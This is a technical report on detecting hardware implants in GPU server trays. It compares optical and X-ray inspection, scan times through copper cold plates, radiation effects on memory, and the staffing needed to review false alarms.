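Ordinary AOI is also a quality check. It looks for faults where the design calls for a part, so it may miss an implant placed where the design has nothing. In *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging*, Weiss (2025) tries to close that gap by running new software on the images the machines already produce. Weiss works for Cybord, which sells visual inspection of electronics.

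Weiss uses one neural network to find every visible component and classify its package, and a second to outline each component's body and solder pads. The software compares the result with a model of normal variation, learned from 20 to 100 reference boards. Another network then sorts the differences into types, such as a missing part, an extra part or a chip soldered on top of another.

The training images came from clean production boards and from scrap boards from recycling centers, some washed and some still dirty. When tested on boards not used in training, the first network found 96% of the components on clean production boards and 89% on dirty scrap boards. Weiss reports that the complete system takes less than a second per board and detects anomalies with more than 99.3% accuracy, under 0.5% false positives and under 1% false negatives.

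The system flagged anomalies relevant to tampering, such as a chip piggybacked on an approved one, a wire added between two points after production, and a crystal oscillator from the wrong manufacturer that looked much like the right one. It also found ordinary supply errors, including a part recorded as Panasonic that was made by Vishay.

But Weiss does not say how many altered boards the system had to find, or who altered them. The 99.3% figure could be based on only a few altered boards, and most of the changes may have been easy to see. Weiss also doesn't describe any trial in which a skilled attacker tried to get an implant past the software, or any test on AI server boards. The images can't show anything under a large package, inside a connector or between the layers of a board.

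It is also unclear whether the false-positive rate applies to boards or to components. At 0.5% of boards, the 360 main boards that reach the reference cluster each day would produce about two false alarms. At 0.5% of components, each board would produce 85, or 30,600 a day in total.

The software's speed is less of a concern. Weiss reports that it takes under 10 milliseconds per component, so 17,000 components would take under 170 seconds even if the software processed them one by one, compared with the hour or more needed to expose the board.

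If an attacker has altered a whole production batch and the 20 to 100 reference boards come from it, the software will treat the implant as part of the normal layout and miss it. A buyer would need to compare the reference boards with the original design files, or tear a few down completely, before relying on them to check 37,800 trays.

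## How long does it take to X-ray a GPU server, and what does the image show?

X-raying a whole tray with its cold plates in place would probably take between 6 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes of machine time. Taking the tray out of its rack, checking it for leaks and putting it back brings the total to between 16 minutes and almost four hours. The range is wide partly because a 3D scan takes far longer than a flat image, and partly because Nvidia and its suppliers don't seem to publish how much copper the X-rays must pass through. Electronics factories X-ray a medium-sized board in about 20 seconds, but their machines are mostly built for light boards without cold plates.

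### Shadows through copper

An X-ray machine has a tube on one side of the object and a detector on the other. The detector records a shadow, which is deeper where the beam has crossed more metal. For X-rays of a single energy, the intensity behind the object is

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity with nothing in the way, x is the thickness of the material and μ is its attenuation coefficient, a measure of how strongly it weakens the beam. Dense metals have a high μ. For copper, μ falls steeply as the energy of the X-rays rises from 60 to 150 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the range that matters most here.

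NIST publishes tables of μ divided by density for 92 elements. Copper has a density of 8.96 grams per cubic centimeter, according to the Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of copper (Cu)*, which makes μ about 4.1 per centimeter at 100 keV and 2.0 at 150 keV. The formula then gives the share of the beam that gets through:

| Copper | At 60 keV | At 100 keV | At 150 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
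| 3 mm | 1.4% | 29% | 55% |
| 1 cm | under 0.0001% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 2 cm | practically nothing | 0.03% | 1.9% |

A cold plate has channels for coolant, so a plate one centimeter thick contains less than a centimeter of copper. But the beam also has to cross the lid, the tray floor and the copper layers of the circuit boards. The calculations below assume that all of this adds up to one centimeter of copper. If the actual total is half that, scans would be several times faster.

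Real machines perform worse than the right-hand column suggests. A tube running at 130 kilovolts (kV) emits X-rays of every energy up to 130 keV, most well below the maximum. PCB Directory's *TR7600 SV Series* lists 130 kV as the top setting for a common factory machine from Taiwan's Test Research (TRI), so that machine produces no 150 keV X-rays. A beam that behaves roughly like 150 keV X-rays requires a tube running at well over 200 kV and a metal filter to remove the low energies.

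The mixture of energies causes another problem, called beam hardening. Copper absorbs the low-energy X-rays first, so the beam leaves with a higher average energy than it had on entering, and a single μ no longer describes the attenuation. In 3D images this produces streaks and false dark areas around dense metal, which is where an inspector would look for an implant.

An inspector would usually notice an implant's solder joints and metal contacts before its silicon. At 100 keV, a silicon chip 0.3 millimeters thick absorbs only 1.3% of the beam, about as much as one ordinary copper layer in a circuit board, while a half-millimeter ball of tin solder absorbs 46%. Raising the energy to get through a cold plate makes the shadows of all these parts fainter, and at 150 keV the solder ball absorbs only about 20%.

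Faint shadows need long exposures because X-rays arrive at random, which makes the count in each pixel fluctuate. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) cites a common rule that a feature is clearly visible when it differs from its surroundings by more than five times the noise. For a 1.3% difference, that takes about 150,000 detected photons across the whole feature. If each pixel covers a 20-micrometer square of the tray, a chip one millimeter square fills 2,500 pixels, so each pixel needs about 60 photons.

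So seeing a bare chip may be physically possible, provided that software has an exact model of the expected background. Copper adds the most exposure time. To get the same number of photons to the detector through one centimeter of copper, the exposure has to be 61 times longer than without it at 100 keV, or 7 times longer at 150 keV.

### Pixel size and number of images

The tube emits X-rays from a very small spot, and the beam spreads out on its way to the detector, so moving the object closer to the tube enlarges its shadow. The magnification is the distance from tube to detector divided by the distance from tube to object. At a magnification of 2.5, a detector pixel 50 micrometers wide covers 20 micrometers of the tray.

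Tall objects can't get close to the tube, so their images are coarser. ViTrox's *V810Ai S2 XLW*, the specifications for a large factory machine, lists a clearance of 50 millimeters above the board at 19 micrometers per pixel, but only 14 millimeters at 11 micrometers. The Chinese equipment site ybzhan.cn lists a similar trade-off for an older TRI machine, the TR7600 SIII, with 50 millimeters at 20 micrometers per pixel and 7 millimeters at 7 micrometers. If a tray is one standard rack unit high, or 44 millimeters, the finest resolution possible on these machines with the lid on would be about 20 micrometers per pixel, which puts 15 pixels across the narrow side of a tiny 0201 part.

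One image covers only a small area at that magnification. The number of images is

views = tray area ÷ (pixels in the detector × pixel size²)

so halving the pixel size quadruples the number of images. Nvidia's tray dimensions don't seem to be public, so this example uses the same assumed interior as the camera inspection, 45 by 75 centimeters. The chip maker Infineon lists a surplus X-ray machine with a 5-megapixel detector, which takes up to six flat images a second. At 20 micrometers per pixel, each image would cover 20 square centimeters and the tray would need 169 of them, not counting overlap.

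Three-dimensional imaging takes longer because the machine has to photograph each area, or field of view, from many angles. The machine that Infineon lists needs at least one second per field. The Japanese manufacturer Omron got its time down from 7.7 seconds to 3.2, according to the Omron engineer Shichiro, in *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system*. The table applies both speeds to the example tray, with no copper in the way:

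| Pixel size | Views per tray | Flat images | 3D images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometers | 675 | 1.9 minutes | 11 to 36 minutes |
| 20 micrometers | 169 | 28 seconds | 3 to 9 minutes |
| 30 micrometers | 75 | 13 seconds | 1 to 4 minutes |

### Baggage and cargo scanners

The quickest option is to send the closed tray through an airport-style baggage scanner. These scanners typically run at about 160 kV and move bags past a line of detectors at around 20 centimeters a second, so a 75-centimeter tray would take less than four seconds.

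The image would be too coarse to reveal anything but crude tampering. Baggage scanners resolve details of roughly a millimeter, which is enough to notice an extra circuit board, battery or radio module, at least where no cold plate is in the way. A chip the size of a grain of rice would cover a few pixels among thousands of similar specks, and a 0201 part would cover less than one pixel. A flat image also overlays all the layers of the server, including the lid, the cold plate, both sides of the board and the wiring between them.

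Cargo scanners can handle a whole rack. They use particle accelerators to produce X-rays of several million electronvolts, which penetrate far more metal, but their images are even coarser, showing details no smaller than a few millimeters. The stacked trays also make the rack hard to image. A vertical beam would pass through all 27 trays, and if each contained a centimeter of copper, fewer than one in a million X-rays at 1 million electronvolts would get through without being absorbed or scattered. A horizontal beam would show each tray as a thin stripe, with everything from one side of the rack to the other overlapping. A cargo scan might reveal a box that doesn't belong in the rack, but an inspector could probably also find it with a flashlight.

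### Factory machines

Electronics manufacturers use automated X-ray inspection (AXI) to check solder joints that cameras can't see, such as the hundreds or thousands of solder balls under a large chip. A conveyor carries the board into the machine, which X-rays it one small area at a time, and software measures the joints.

For a long time, speed was the main obstacle to X-raying every board. Shichiro's *High-speed Inspection Technology by Continuous Movement between Fields of View* describes a customer that makes car electronics and needed an inspection time of 37 seconds or less on its production line. Omron's older machine took about 70 seconds per board because it stopped for every image. Its successor, the VT-X750, takes images while moving, which cut the time to about 35 seconds. Shichiro reports that a later version also keeps moving from one field of view to the next, making it 1.5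 times faster again.

Omron's current datasheet, *VT-X750*, lists about 20 seconds, excluding loading and unloading, for a 3D inspection of both sides of a medium-sized board, including two packages with 2,000 to 3,000 contacts each. Shichiro describes a medium board as 200 millimeters square in one article and 250 millimeters square in the other. The example tray has five to eight times that area, so inspecting it at the same speed would take about two to three minutes.

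TRI seems to advertise the speed of its X-ray machines mainly by comparing them with its own older models. Silicon Semiconductor's *New high throughput X-ray inspection system* reports that the TR7600 SV performs up to 20% better than the TR7600 SIII, but that figure can't be converted to seconds per board.

These times apply to bare boards. ViTrox says its machine can detect an unwanted solder bridge 45 micrometers wide, but only if nothing in the beam absorbs X-rays except an ordinary multilayer board. A cold plate breaks that condition. A buyer who wanted factory speed would have to remove the cold plates first, and that teardown takes at least 75 minutes, compared with two or three minutes in the machine.

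A complete tray probably wouldn't fit anyway. Nvidia doesn't seem to publish tray weights, but if the trays make up half of a rack's 1,800 kilograms, each weighs about 33 kilograms. None of the machines below can take an object of that weight that is also 75 centimeters long:

| Machine | Largest object | Weight limit | Problem with the example tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omron VT-X750-XL | 120 × 66 cm | 15 kg | Too heavy |
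| Omron VT-X850 | 61 × 51.5 cm | 40 kg | Too long |
| ViTrox V810Ai S2 XLW | 132 × 132 cm | 25 kg | Too heavy |
| TRI TR7600 SIII | 90 × 46 cm | 12 kg | Too heavy |

Omron's VT-X850 comes closest to what a server tray requires. Omron advertises a high-power tube for parts with thick heatsinks or shielding, and recommends the machine for finished assemblies such as electric-car power modules (*High-speed CT X-ray automated inspection system VT-X850*). Its pixels are 15 to 30 micrometers, about right for a tray, but Omron gives no scan time. ViTrox (2021) says it developed its machine for server boards, so manufacturers do build large models when there is demand. Building a version that accepts a 33-kilogram tray looks like ordinary engineering, but someone would have to order it well before the first racks arrive.

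Each type of board also needs its own inspection program. ViTrox says writing one from the board's design file takes between four hours and a day and a half. A Vera Rubin compute tray contains six types of module, so writing the programs would take between three and nine working days. This only has to be done once per design, and a buyer with the design files could finish it before deliveries begin.

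Like ordinary automated optical inspection (AOI), an automated X-ray inspection (AXI) program checks only the places listed in the design, in this case solder joints. To look for tampering, the inspector would have to save the complete images and compare them with a known-good reference.

### The Florida estimate

Readers who search the research literature for the speed of X-ray inspection will probably find a much longer time. *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compares nine ways of imaging a circuit board to find implants. Its table lists the speed of X-ray imaging as "Hours" and the cost as about $1,000 to $6,000. The article is still a useful guide to what each method can reveal.

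Neither number describes a factory machine. Mehta and colleagues define speed in a footnote as the time to take one image. A detailed 3D scan in a laboratory could plausibly take hours, but Omron's machines scan a whole board in seconds because they use coarser pixels and far fewer angles.

The cost comes from the online catalog of NeutronOptics, a company in Grenoble. The table lists the same price range, from the same seller, for neutron imaging, which normally needs a nuclear reactor or a particle accelerator. Neither can be bought for $6,000, so the price must be for a camera alone, without the source, the shielding or the machinery that moves the board. About a page later, Mehta and colleagues call 3D X-ray imaging slow, expensive and demanding to maintain. A complete factory X-ray machine weighs several tons and costs far more than $6,000.

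### Computed tomography and laminography

In computed tomography (CT), the object usually turns through a full circle while the detector takes hundreds of images, and a computer combines them into a 3D model. The inspector can then look at one layer at a time, without other layers overlapping it as they do in a flat image.

*Deep Learning Based Workflow for Accelerated Industrial X-ray Computed Tomography* (Rahman, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a CT scan of the kind of metal part it studies typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. The scan time is the number of angles times the number of images averaged at each angle times the exposure for each image. For example, 580 angles with four one-second exposures each take 39 minutes. The team, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Zeiss, scanned 3D-printed parts with a 225 kV X-ray tube, including some parts with a base just 15 millimeters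 across.

They then cut the number of angles to between a quarter and a third of the original, which would normally fill the 3D model with noise and streaks. One neural network corrects for beam hardening, and another, trained on pairs of poor and good scans, cleans up the result. The scans were up to 70% shorter. A 70% reduction would shorten a scan of 30 to 60 minutes to 9 to 18 minutes.

The saving may not carry over to servers. Each test part was made of a single alloy, which the correction for beam hardening relies on, whereas a server tray mixes copper, tin, silicon, plastic and fiberglass. The network also missed some pores in a part made of a nickel-cobalt alloy, which it had not seen in training. Missing a few pores might be acceptable in quality control, but software that removes small irregularities could also remove the one tiny added part that an inspector is looking for.

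A tray is also the wrong shape for ordinary CT. As the tray turns, the beam must at some point cross it edge-on, through 45 centimeters of hardware. If a tenth of that path is copper, only about 0.01% of the beam gets through, even at 150 keV. If the full width of the tray must fit on a detector 2,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers at least 0.2 millimeters, ten times as much as in the flat images above.

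Laminography solves the edge-on problem by keeping the tray flat. The beam passes through the tray at a slant while either the tube and detector circle on opposite sides or the tray turns. Software then reconstructs the layers, although less sharply in depth than full CT. Mehta and colleagues consider laminography better suited to circuit boards. Omron calls its method CT, but its machines also keep the board flat.

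Specialized laminography machines can image fine detail in small samples. Shimadzu's *Xslicer SMX-6010* resolves features as small as one micrometer, using a 160 kV tube and a beam angle of 45 or 60 degrees. But it takes samples of at most 47 by 42 centimeters and 5 kilograms, so it could examine a single board from a tray but not the whole tray.

When a whole tray is scanned, a beam slanted at 45 degrees has to cross 1.4 centimeters of copper where the copper is one centimeter thick, so the exposure at 150 keV has to be about 17 times as long as with no copper. A 3D scan at 20 micrometers per pixel would then take 47 to 150 minutes instead of 3 to 9. At 100 keV, which is closer to what a 130 kV tube delivers, the 9-minute scan would take about 50 hours. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because part of each scan is movement rather than exposure, and a more powerful tube would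 shorten the exposure.

| Method | Smallest detail | Scan time per tray | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage scanner | about 1 mm | under 4 seconds | Small parts, overlapping layers |
| Factory AXI without cold plates | 10 to 30 micrometers per pixel | 2 to 3 minutes | Places the program doesn't check |
| Laminography through 1 cm of copper | 20 micrometers per pixel | 47 to 150 minutes | Faint parts near dense metal |
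| CT of a whole tray | at least 0.2 mm per pixel | probably over an hour | Small parts, areas that the beam can't cross edge-on |

Companies mostly use high-resolution 3D imaging to study individual failures. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, describes using CT to find out why data center boards and cooling parts failed, and notes that many features are at the edge of what CT can detect. Zeiss, which sells 3D X-ray microscopes, says a single measurement of a chip package takes 5 to 300 minutes. A Vera Rubin tray has up to about 48 chips on average, so measuring each chip once would take four hours to ten days.

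In Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging*, Brad Perkins, a product manager at the equipment maker Nordson, says that chip manufacturers can't spend an hour on every chip, and that a single image taken at an angle is much faster than a full 3D reconstruction. A server buyer could similarly take flat and angled images of every tray and save 3D scans for places that look wrong.

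### Imaging the inside of a chip

Finding a backdoor in the silicon itself would take images hundreds of times sharper than a tray scan, and X-ray imaging is much slower at that scale. Fonseca and colleagues at NIST scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometers of a chip made with 130-nanometer technology, which was current around 2001. They aimed an electron microscope's beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, which produced X-rays right next to the circuit and magnified its shadow 25,000 times. The scan took just over 10 hours, compared with 210 hours in the group's earlier work, because a new detector collected far more of the X-rays. The image resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometers, and less than two hours of data would have given nearly the same result.

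A large GPU chip has an area of around 800 square millimeters. If its wiring is 5 micrometers deep, the wiring would fill more than 3 million pieces of the size that Fonseca and colleagues scanned. At two hours per piece, one machine would take about 760 years to scan the chip. The chip would also be unusable afterwards, because the team had to grind the sample down until only six layers of circuitry and a few micrometers of silicon remained.

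A synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, can image finer detail. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography* that scanning and reconstructing a piece of chip measuring 100 by 100 by 5 micrometers takes more than two months with conventional methods. They trained a neural network to fill in missing data, which reduced the viewing angles needed from 349 to 29 and cut the total time 108-fold on a small test volume.

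If the same saving held for larger pieces, an 800-square-millimeter chip would still take more than a century to image. The network also fills the gaps using what it learned about normal circuits from other parts of the same chip. Kang and colleagues say it would need retraining for significantly different structures, such as wires at 45 degrees. An attacker's change could be such a structure, and nobody would have examples of it to train on.

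### Radiation and memory chips

X-rays can damage electronics. They knock electrons loose in a chip's insulating layers, and some of the charge stays trapped there. As it builds up, transistors may switch at the wrong voltage and memory cells may lose their contents sooner. The damage accumulates over repeated scans, so a tray already X-rayed at the factory arrives with part of its radiation tolerance used up, and "periodic" inspections under SR-10 would use up more.

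X-ray damage is the greatest concern for high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips next to the processor in a GPU package. Semiconductor Engineering reports that overexposure can impair the memory's performance and reliability. The stacks also scatter X-rays, which makes the image noisier and gives operators a reason to use longer exposures. The article recommends switching the beam off while the machine moves, filtering out unneeded energies and taking fewer images, but it doesn't give a dose at which the memory fails.

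Equipment makers design their machines to limit the radiation dose to components. Shichiro reports that shorter scans and an aluminum filter cut the dose from Omron's VT-X750 to 23% of the older model's. The filter stops low-energy X-rays, which affect memory chips and other semiconductors. Earlier versions of the machine could predict only the dose to the whole board. Customers therefore set the beam low as a precaution, which made the images worse, and some components still received too much. The latest version's software maps the dose for each component.

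These precautions show that manufacturers worry about the dose, but they don't show that a normal scan does harm. Factories routinely X-ray boards with memory on them, which suggests that an ordinary AXI scan is safe for most parts. But to scan through a cold plate, the tube has to emit 7 to 17 times as many X-rays, even at 150 keV. The chips receive all of that extra dose if the beam reaches them before the copper. The operator should therefore place the tray with its cold plates facing the tube, so that the copper absorbs most of the beam before it reaches the memory.

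A buyer could test whether X-rays damage the hardware by using a few spare trays. Technicians would expose them to perhaps ten times the planned dose, run a memory test, and compare their error rates over the following weeks with those of trays that weren't X-rayed. They would also need to check the firmware again after the scan, because the flash chips that hold it store data as trapped charge, which X-rays can disturb. The GPU's manufacturer may already have results from such tests, and its agreement would matter for the warranty anyway.

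### Time per tray

The low estimate is for flat images of a closed tray at 20 micrometers per pixel. The imaging that took 28 seconds in the earlier example would take three and a half minutes through one centimeter of copper with a beam of about 150 keV, or half an hour with a beam of 100 keV. The images would show most implants with their own solder joints, except where denser parts hide them, but all the layers would overlap.

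The high estimate assumes a 3D laminography scan of the same tray, at the slower of the two speeds. The scan could separate the two sides of a board and show whether something lies beneath a large package or between the board's layers. In both estimates the technician leaves the lid on, so the handling times are those of the camera inspection minus its lid, photography and comparison steps.

| Step | Low (minutes) | High (minutes) |
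|---|---|---|
| Load, align and unload | 2 | 10 |
| Scan | 4 | 150 |
| **Time in the machine** | **6** | **160** |
| Check labels, remove the tray, leak-test it, return it and stress-test it | 10 | 70 |
| **Total per tray** | **16** | **230** |

These totals leave out the time a person spends studying the images. They also assume a machine that combines the tube of an industrial CT scanner with the speed of an AXI machine and accepts a 33-kilogram tray. X-raying the reference cluster's 270 trays a day would take 2 to 30 such machines running around the clock, or 5 to 126 running 40 hours a week.

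## How much skilled work does it take to read the images and settle alarms?

Reading the images and settling alarms would take about 13 people working full time at the reference cluster, if software raised one false alarm per 10,000 components and each alarm took three minutes to settle. Both numbers are assumptions. The false-alarm rate is less certain, and nobody seems to have measured it for tampering checks on AI servers. One or two people could do the work if there were a tenth as many alarms, but it would take about 1,400 people at the false-alarm rate of one real production line.

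### Subtracting images and listing parts

Comparing a board with a golden reference starts with aligning the images, because two photographs of the same board never match exactly. The program in *ChangeChip* (2021) picks out distinctive points in both images, pairs them up and calculates how to line the new image up with the reference. It also matches their brightness, so that dimmer lighting isn't mistaken for a darker part.

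Software can then subtract one image from the other and flag every pixel where

|new image − reference| > threshold

*RefDiffNet* (2026) describes this kind of comparison as common in early board inspection. The threshold for flagging a difference is hard to choose. The photographs of one tray contain about 375 million pixels. If the random noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of three times the noise will flag about a million pixels because of noise alone. A threshold of five times the noise will flag about 200, but it will also miss faint real differences. Newer programs therefore compare small patches of the image and group similar mismatches.

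The other approach is to turn the image into a parts list. Software finds and identifies each component, reads any markings, and checks the result against the bill of materials, which is the manufacturer's list of every part on the board. An extra capacitor shows up as an extra line. This method is less sensitive to lighting than subtraction, but it misses changes to the wiring. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce, 2026) describes an attack that alters the width of a copper trace so that it ages faster. An inspector might not notice the change.

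### Buyers with and without the design files

Mehta and colleagues, the University of Florida group that gave the long X-ray estimate, call their version of the parts-list method AutoBoM, short for automatic bill of materials. It cleans up the image, extracts features such as color and shape, classifies the components and writes a parts list or layout file.

The next step depends on who is inspecting. A manufacturer has the real bill of materials, the layout and often a trusted board, so software can do the comparison. An ordinary customer has only the board being inspected, and has to send the list of parts to an expert or back to the manufacturer to learn whether each one belongs there.

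A company buying 1,400 racks doesn't own the layout files for Nvidia's boards, but it could make access to them a condition of the order. It could also ask the supplier to compare the images with the files, although an attacker inside the supplier might have added the implant to the files too. Without the files, the buyer can still compare the trays with one another, which could expose an implant in five of the 25,200 compute trays but not an implant in every tray.

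Mehta and colleagues tried two versions of AutoBoM on microscope photographs. The first removed everything green, assuming it was bare board, and classified what was left by color and shape. The second used a neural network, which found only capacitors because the team lacked labeled examples of anything else. They call the results promising in controlled conditions but report a significant loss of accuracy, which they don't quantify, in realistic ones, where the board's color and material, the lighting and the density of components all vary. A fixed camera rig at a data center would keep the lighting constant, but it wouldn't remove the difficulty of reading a board with 17,000 densely packed components.

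Storing the data is a smaller burden. Mehta and colleagues note that the data for one board can take up hundreds of gigabytes. At 200 gigabytes a tray, the reference cluster would produce 54 terabytes a day.

### Harmless differences

Many of the differences that software finds will be real but harmless. Manufacturers often approve several suppliers for a common part, and a factory that runs out of one brand may switch to another mid-batch. The new part may differ in color or markings, or look different in an X-ray. Engineers also revise boards during production, for example by adding a resistor to fix a fault or leaving a position empty. With parts from more than 80 suppliers and deliveries spread over 20 weeks, a buyer should expect both kinds of change.

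If the factory changed the brand of a capacitor that appears 200 times on each main board, software would raise 7,200 alarms per rack, or 72,000 a day. A reviewer could settle them all at once by checking the supplier's change notice and adding the new capacitor to the reference. The workload therefore depends heavily on how well software groups similar alarms. But each addition widens the range of parts the software accepts, and an attacker who knew the approved substitutes could build an implant that looks like one.

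The tests that factories already run don't avoid this problem, because automated optical inspection (AOI) and automated X-ray inspection (AXI) check for bad soldering only where the design has a part. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) explains that in AOI, an engineer decides what to measure at each joint, such as how far a part has shifted or rotated, and sets the acceptable range. I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, describes a factory where the X-ray machine checked for unwanted solder bridges, open joints and joints with too little solder. Stricter solder limits would produce more alarms without making an implant elsewhere on the board any easier to find.

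### Measured error rates

The most relevant experiment concerns circuit boards in gas pumps. In Brazil and India, fraudsters alter these boards so that the display shows more fuel than the customer receives, and some switch the fraud off by remote control during inspections. *Image-Based Detection of Modifications in PCBs with Deep Convolutional Autoencoders* (De Oliveira, Nassu and Wehrmeister, 2022) describes software built to spot such changes in ordinary photographs.

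Researchers trained neural networks to compress and redraw pictures of one unmodified board. Because the networks had seen only clean boards, they redrew an added part badly or left it out. The software then flagged differences of ten pixels or more between the original picture and the redrawn one. The test set had 55 photographs with modifications, such as added chips and wires, and 55 without. In four of the six board regions tested, the software could separate the two groups perfectly. It found 84% of the altered pixels on average, and 79% of the pixels it flagged had been altered.

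That is a good result for photographs with uneven lighting and varying camera angles, but the test was small. Even if the software raised no false alarms on 55 clean images, the true rate could be about 5% per image. An X-ray of a whole tray at 20 micrometers per pixel takes 169 images, so a 5% rate would mean about eight false alarms per tray. De Oliveira and colleagues also used the modified test images to scale the software's output, but a buyer has no real implants to use for this. They made the modifications themselves, to resemble actual frauds, and they acknowledge that photographs can't reveal a swapped memory chip.

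False alarms look much worse in data from normal production. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) analyzed nine days of output from a real factory, a total of 15,387 identical boards with 128 components each. Inspection machines flagged about 21,500 components, and people confirmed only about 4% of those as faulty. That is roughly 10,500 false alarms per million components, though the paper is inconsistent about which of two machines raised the flags. About one in five of the faults that people confirmed also turned out to be harmless when a second operator looked at them under a microscope.

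These were soldering alarms, and factories set their limits cautiously because a missed fault is expensive. Software that looks only for added or swapped parts might raise far fewer alarms. Weiss's AOI software, for example, had a false positive rate under 0.5%, although it is unclear whether that is a percentage of boards or of components.

None of these tests used changes made by a real adversary who was trying to avoid detection. *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements*, a NIST report (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022), lists the difficulty of measuring how well physical checks work as one of the main barriers to using them. It recommends standard test articles, so that different laboratories can try their methods on the same known alterations.

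They also cite a real attack from the early 1980s, in which Soviet agents intercepted electric typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and added circuits that recorded and transmitted every keystroke. The National Security Agency eventually found the implants by X-raying the machines. This shows that X-rays can expose a state's implant, but a typewriter has far fewer parts than a server, and one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

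### Alarms per week

A rack has about 1.3 million components, so 100 false alarms per million components would mean 130 alarms per rack. The reference cluster receives 70 racks a week, so it would have 9,100 alarms a week. At three minutes each, settling them would take 455 hours, the work of 13 people at 35 productive hours a week each. The table also shows rates ten times lower and higher, and the rate from Rao and colleagues' factory.

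| False alarms per million components | Alarms per rack | Alarms a week | Hours a week | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 910 | 46 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 130 | 9,100 | 455 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 91,000 | 4,550 | 130 |
| 10,500 | 13,650 | 955,500 | 47,775 | 1,365 |

In the 13-person case, each tray produces about five alarms and needs 14 minutes of a reviewer's time, nearly as long as the fastest complete inspection by camera or X-ray. The lowest rate in the table would be hard to reach, because in the factory that I-Connect007 describes, genuine solder faults alone turned up at about 10 per million joints on one type of board.

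The three minutes per alarm is meant for opening the two images, comparing them, looking up the part and recording a decision. Someone who only has to judge a solder joint can work much faster. At ten seconds per alarm, the bottom row would need 76 people. Photographs taken with the cold plates in place show only about half of the components, so they would produce about half as many alarms.

Machine learning can filter the alarms before people see them. Pfab and Rothering, who studied this at Siemens, aimed to remove 40% of the manual work while missing no more than 1% of real defects, a target they consider realistic for factories. At the reference cluster, a 40% cut would reduce the number of reviewers from 13 to eight. But Pfab and Rothering found that a model chosen by the usual research methods would have failed in their case. The factory's data changed over time, and false calls outnumbered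 real defects by about 99 to 1.

Reducing false alarms also carries a security risk. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reviews several filters that work well on other products and cautions that an aggressive filter may suppress genuine defects. A factory can check for this because it sees real defects every day, but a server buyer may never see a real implant and so can't tell whether the filter has suppressed one.

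Human reviewers face the same problem. Over 20 weeks, the 13 reviewers would handle 182,000 false alarms. If an attacker had altered five trays and the software flagged all five, about one alarm in 36,000 would be real. A reviewer who had dismissed thousands of false alarms in a row might well dismiss a real one too.

*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes how physicists inspect silicon sensors for the CMS particle detector at CERN. Their software picks out suspicious images for a person to check. Because the physicists worried that inspectors would simply agree with the software, they mix in 10% of the images it judged normal, which also helps them catch defects it missed. A server buyer could similarly mix in pictures of implants that its own staff had soldered onto spare boards. One planted image per hundred alarms would add 1% to the work and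 show which reviewers had stopped paying attention.

### Alarms that images can't settle

Some alarms will remain open after a reviewer has compared the images, and the next step is usually to take a better image. At a factory in Milpitas, California, engineers found that their AXI machine raised many false alarms on stacked chip packages, so they checked the flagged joints with a second, two-dimensional X-ray machine before repairing anything, according to I-Connect007. An inspector could likewise check a flagged part with an angled or close-up view, or ask the supplier whether the part belongs there, if the supplier is not itself under suspicion.

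An electrical test might detect implants that pictures miss. Mehta and colleagues point out that ordinary factory tests reveal an implant only if it changes a connection or function they happen to check. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measures how the copper network that distributes power across a board responds to electrical signals. Altering the board changes this response, which software compares with that of a trusted board. The method worked in tests on seven commercial boards with seven kinds of alteration. A server board has thousands of parts connected to its power network, so normal variation might hide the effect of one tiny implant.

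If doubt remains, a specialist has to remove the part and examine it in a laboratory. The methods that give the strongest evidence usually destroy the part, and they need special facilities, skilled analysts and a lot of time per device, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026).

Technicians can replace the suspicious module with a spare and put the tray into service without waiting for the laboratory. Someone still has to examine the old module, because a confirmed implant would cast doubt on every other tray from the same factory.

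Alarms that the images can't settle could take as much work as all the others combined. If 1% of the 9,100 weekly alarms remained unsettled and each took a specialist four hours, they would require 364 hours a week, or about ten more people. If only 0.1% remained unsettled, one specialist could handle them. Both percentages and the four hours are guesses, but this share affects staffing enough that a buyer should measure it in a trial as carefully as the total number of alarms.

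### Reviewers and specialists

The work calls for people with different skills. A person could probably learn in a few weeks to decide whether two highlighted patches show the same capacitor. Electronics factories already employ people to do something similar, although they look for bad solder.

Operating an X-ray machine and interpreting difficult images take more training. Industrial radiographers usually hold a certificate under a scheme such as ISO 9712, an international standard with three levels. At level 2 they can set up a test and interpret the results, and at level 3 they can write the procedures. Qualifying takes weeks of courses and months of supervised practice. Many radiographers work on welds and castings, so they would still have to learn what belongs on a server board.

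The scarcest specialists are those who can work out what an unknown part does. The closest established field is hardware reverse engineering, which reconstructs a chip's circuit from images of its layers. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers from two decades of this research. They report that the work requires skilled professionals and equipment costing millions of dollars, and that it is used mainly for national security and supply-chain assurance. The field also lacks the kind of large hobbyist community that trains newcomers to software reverse engineering. Past research is hard to build on, since Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven papers.

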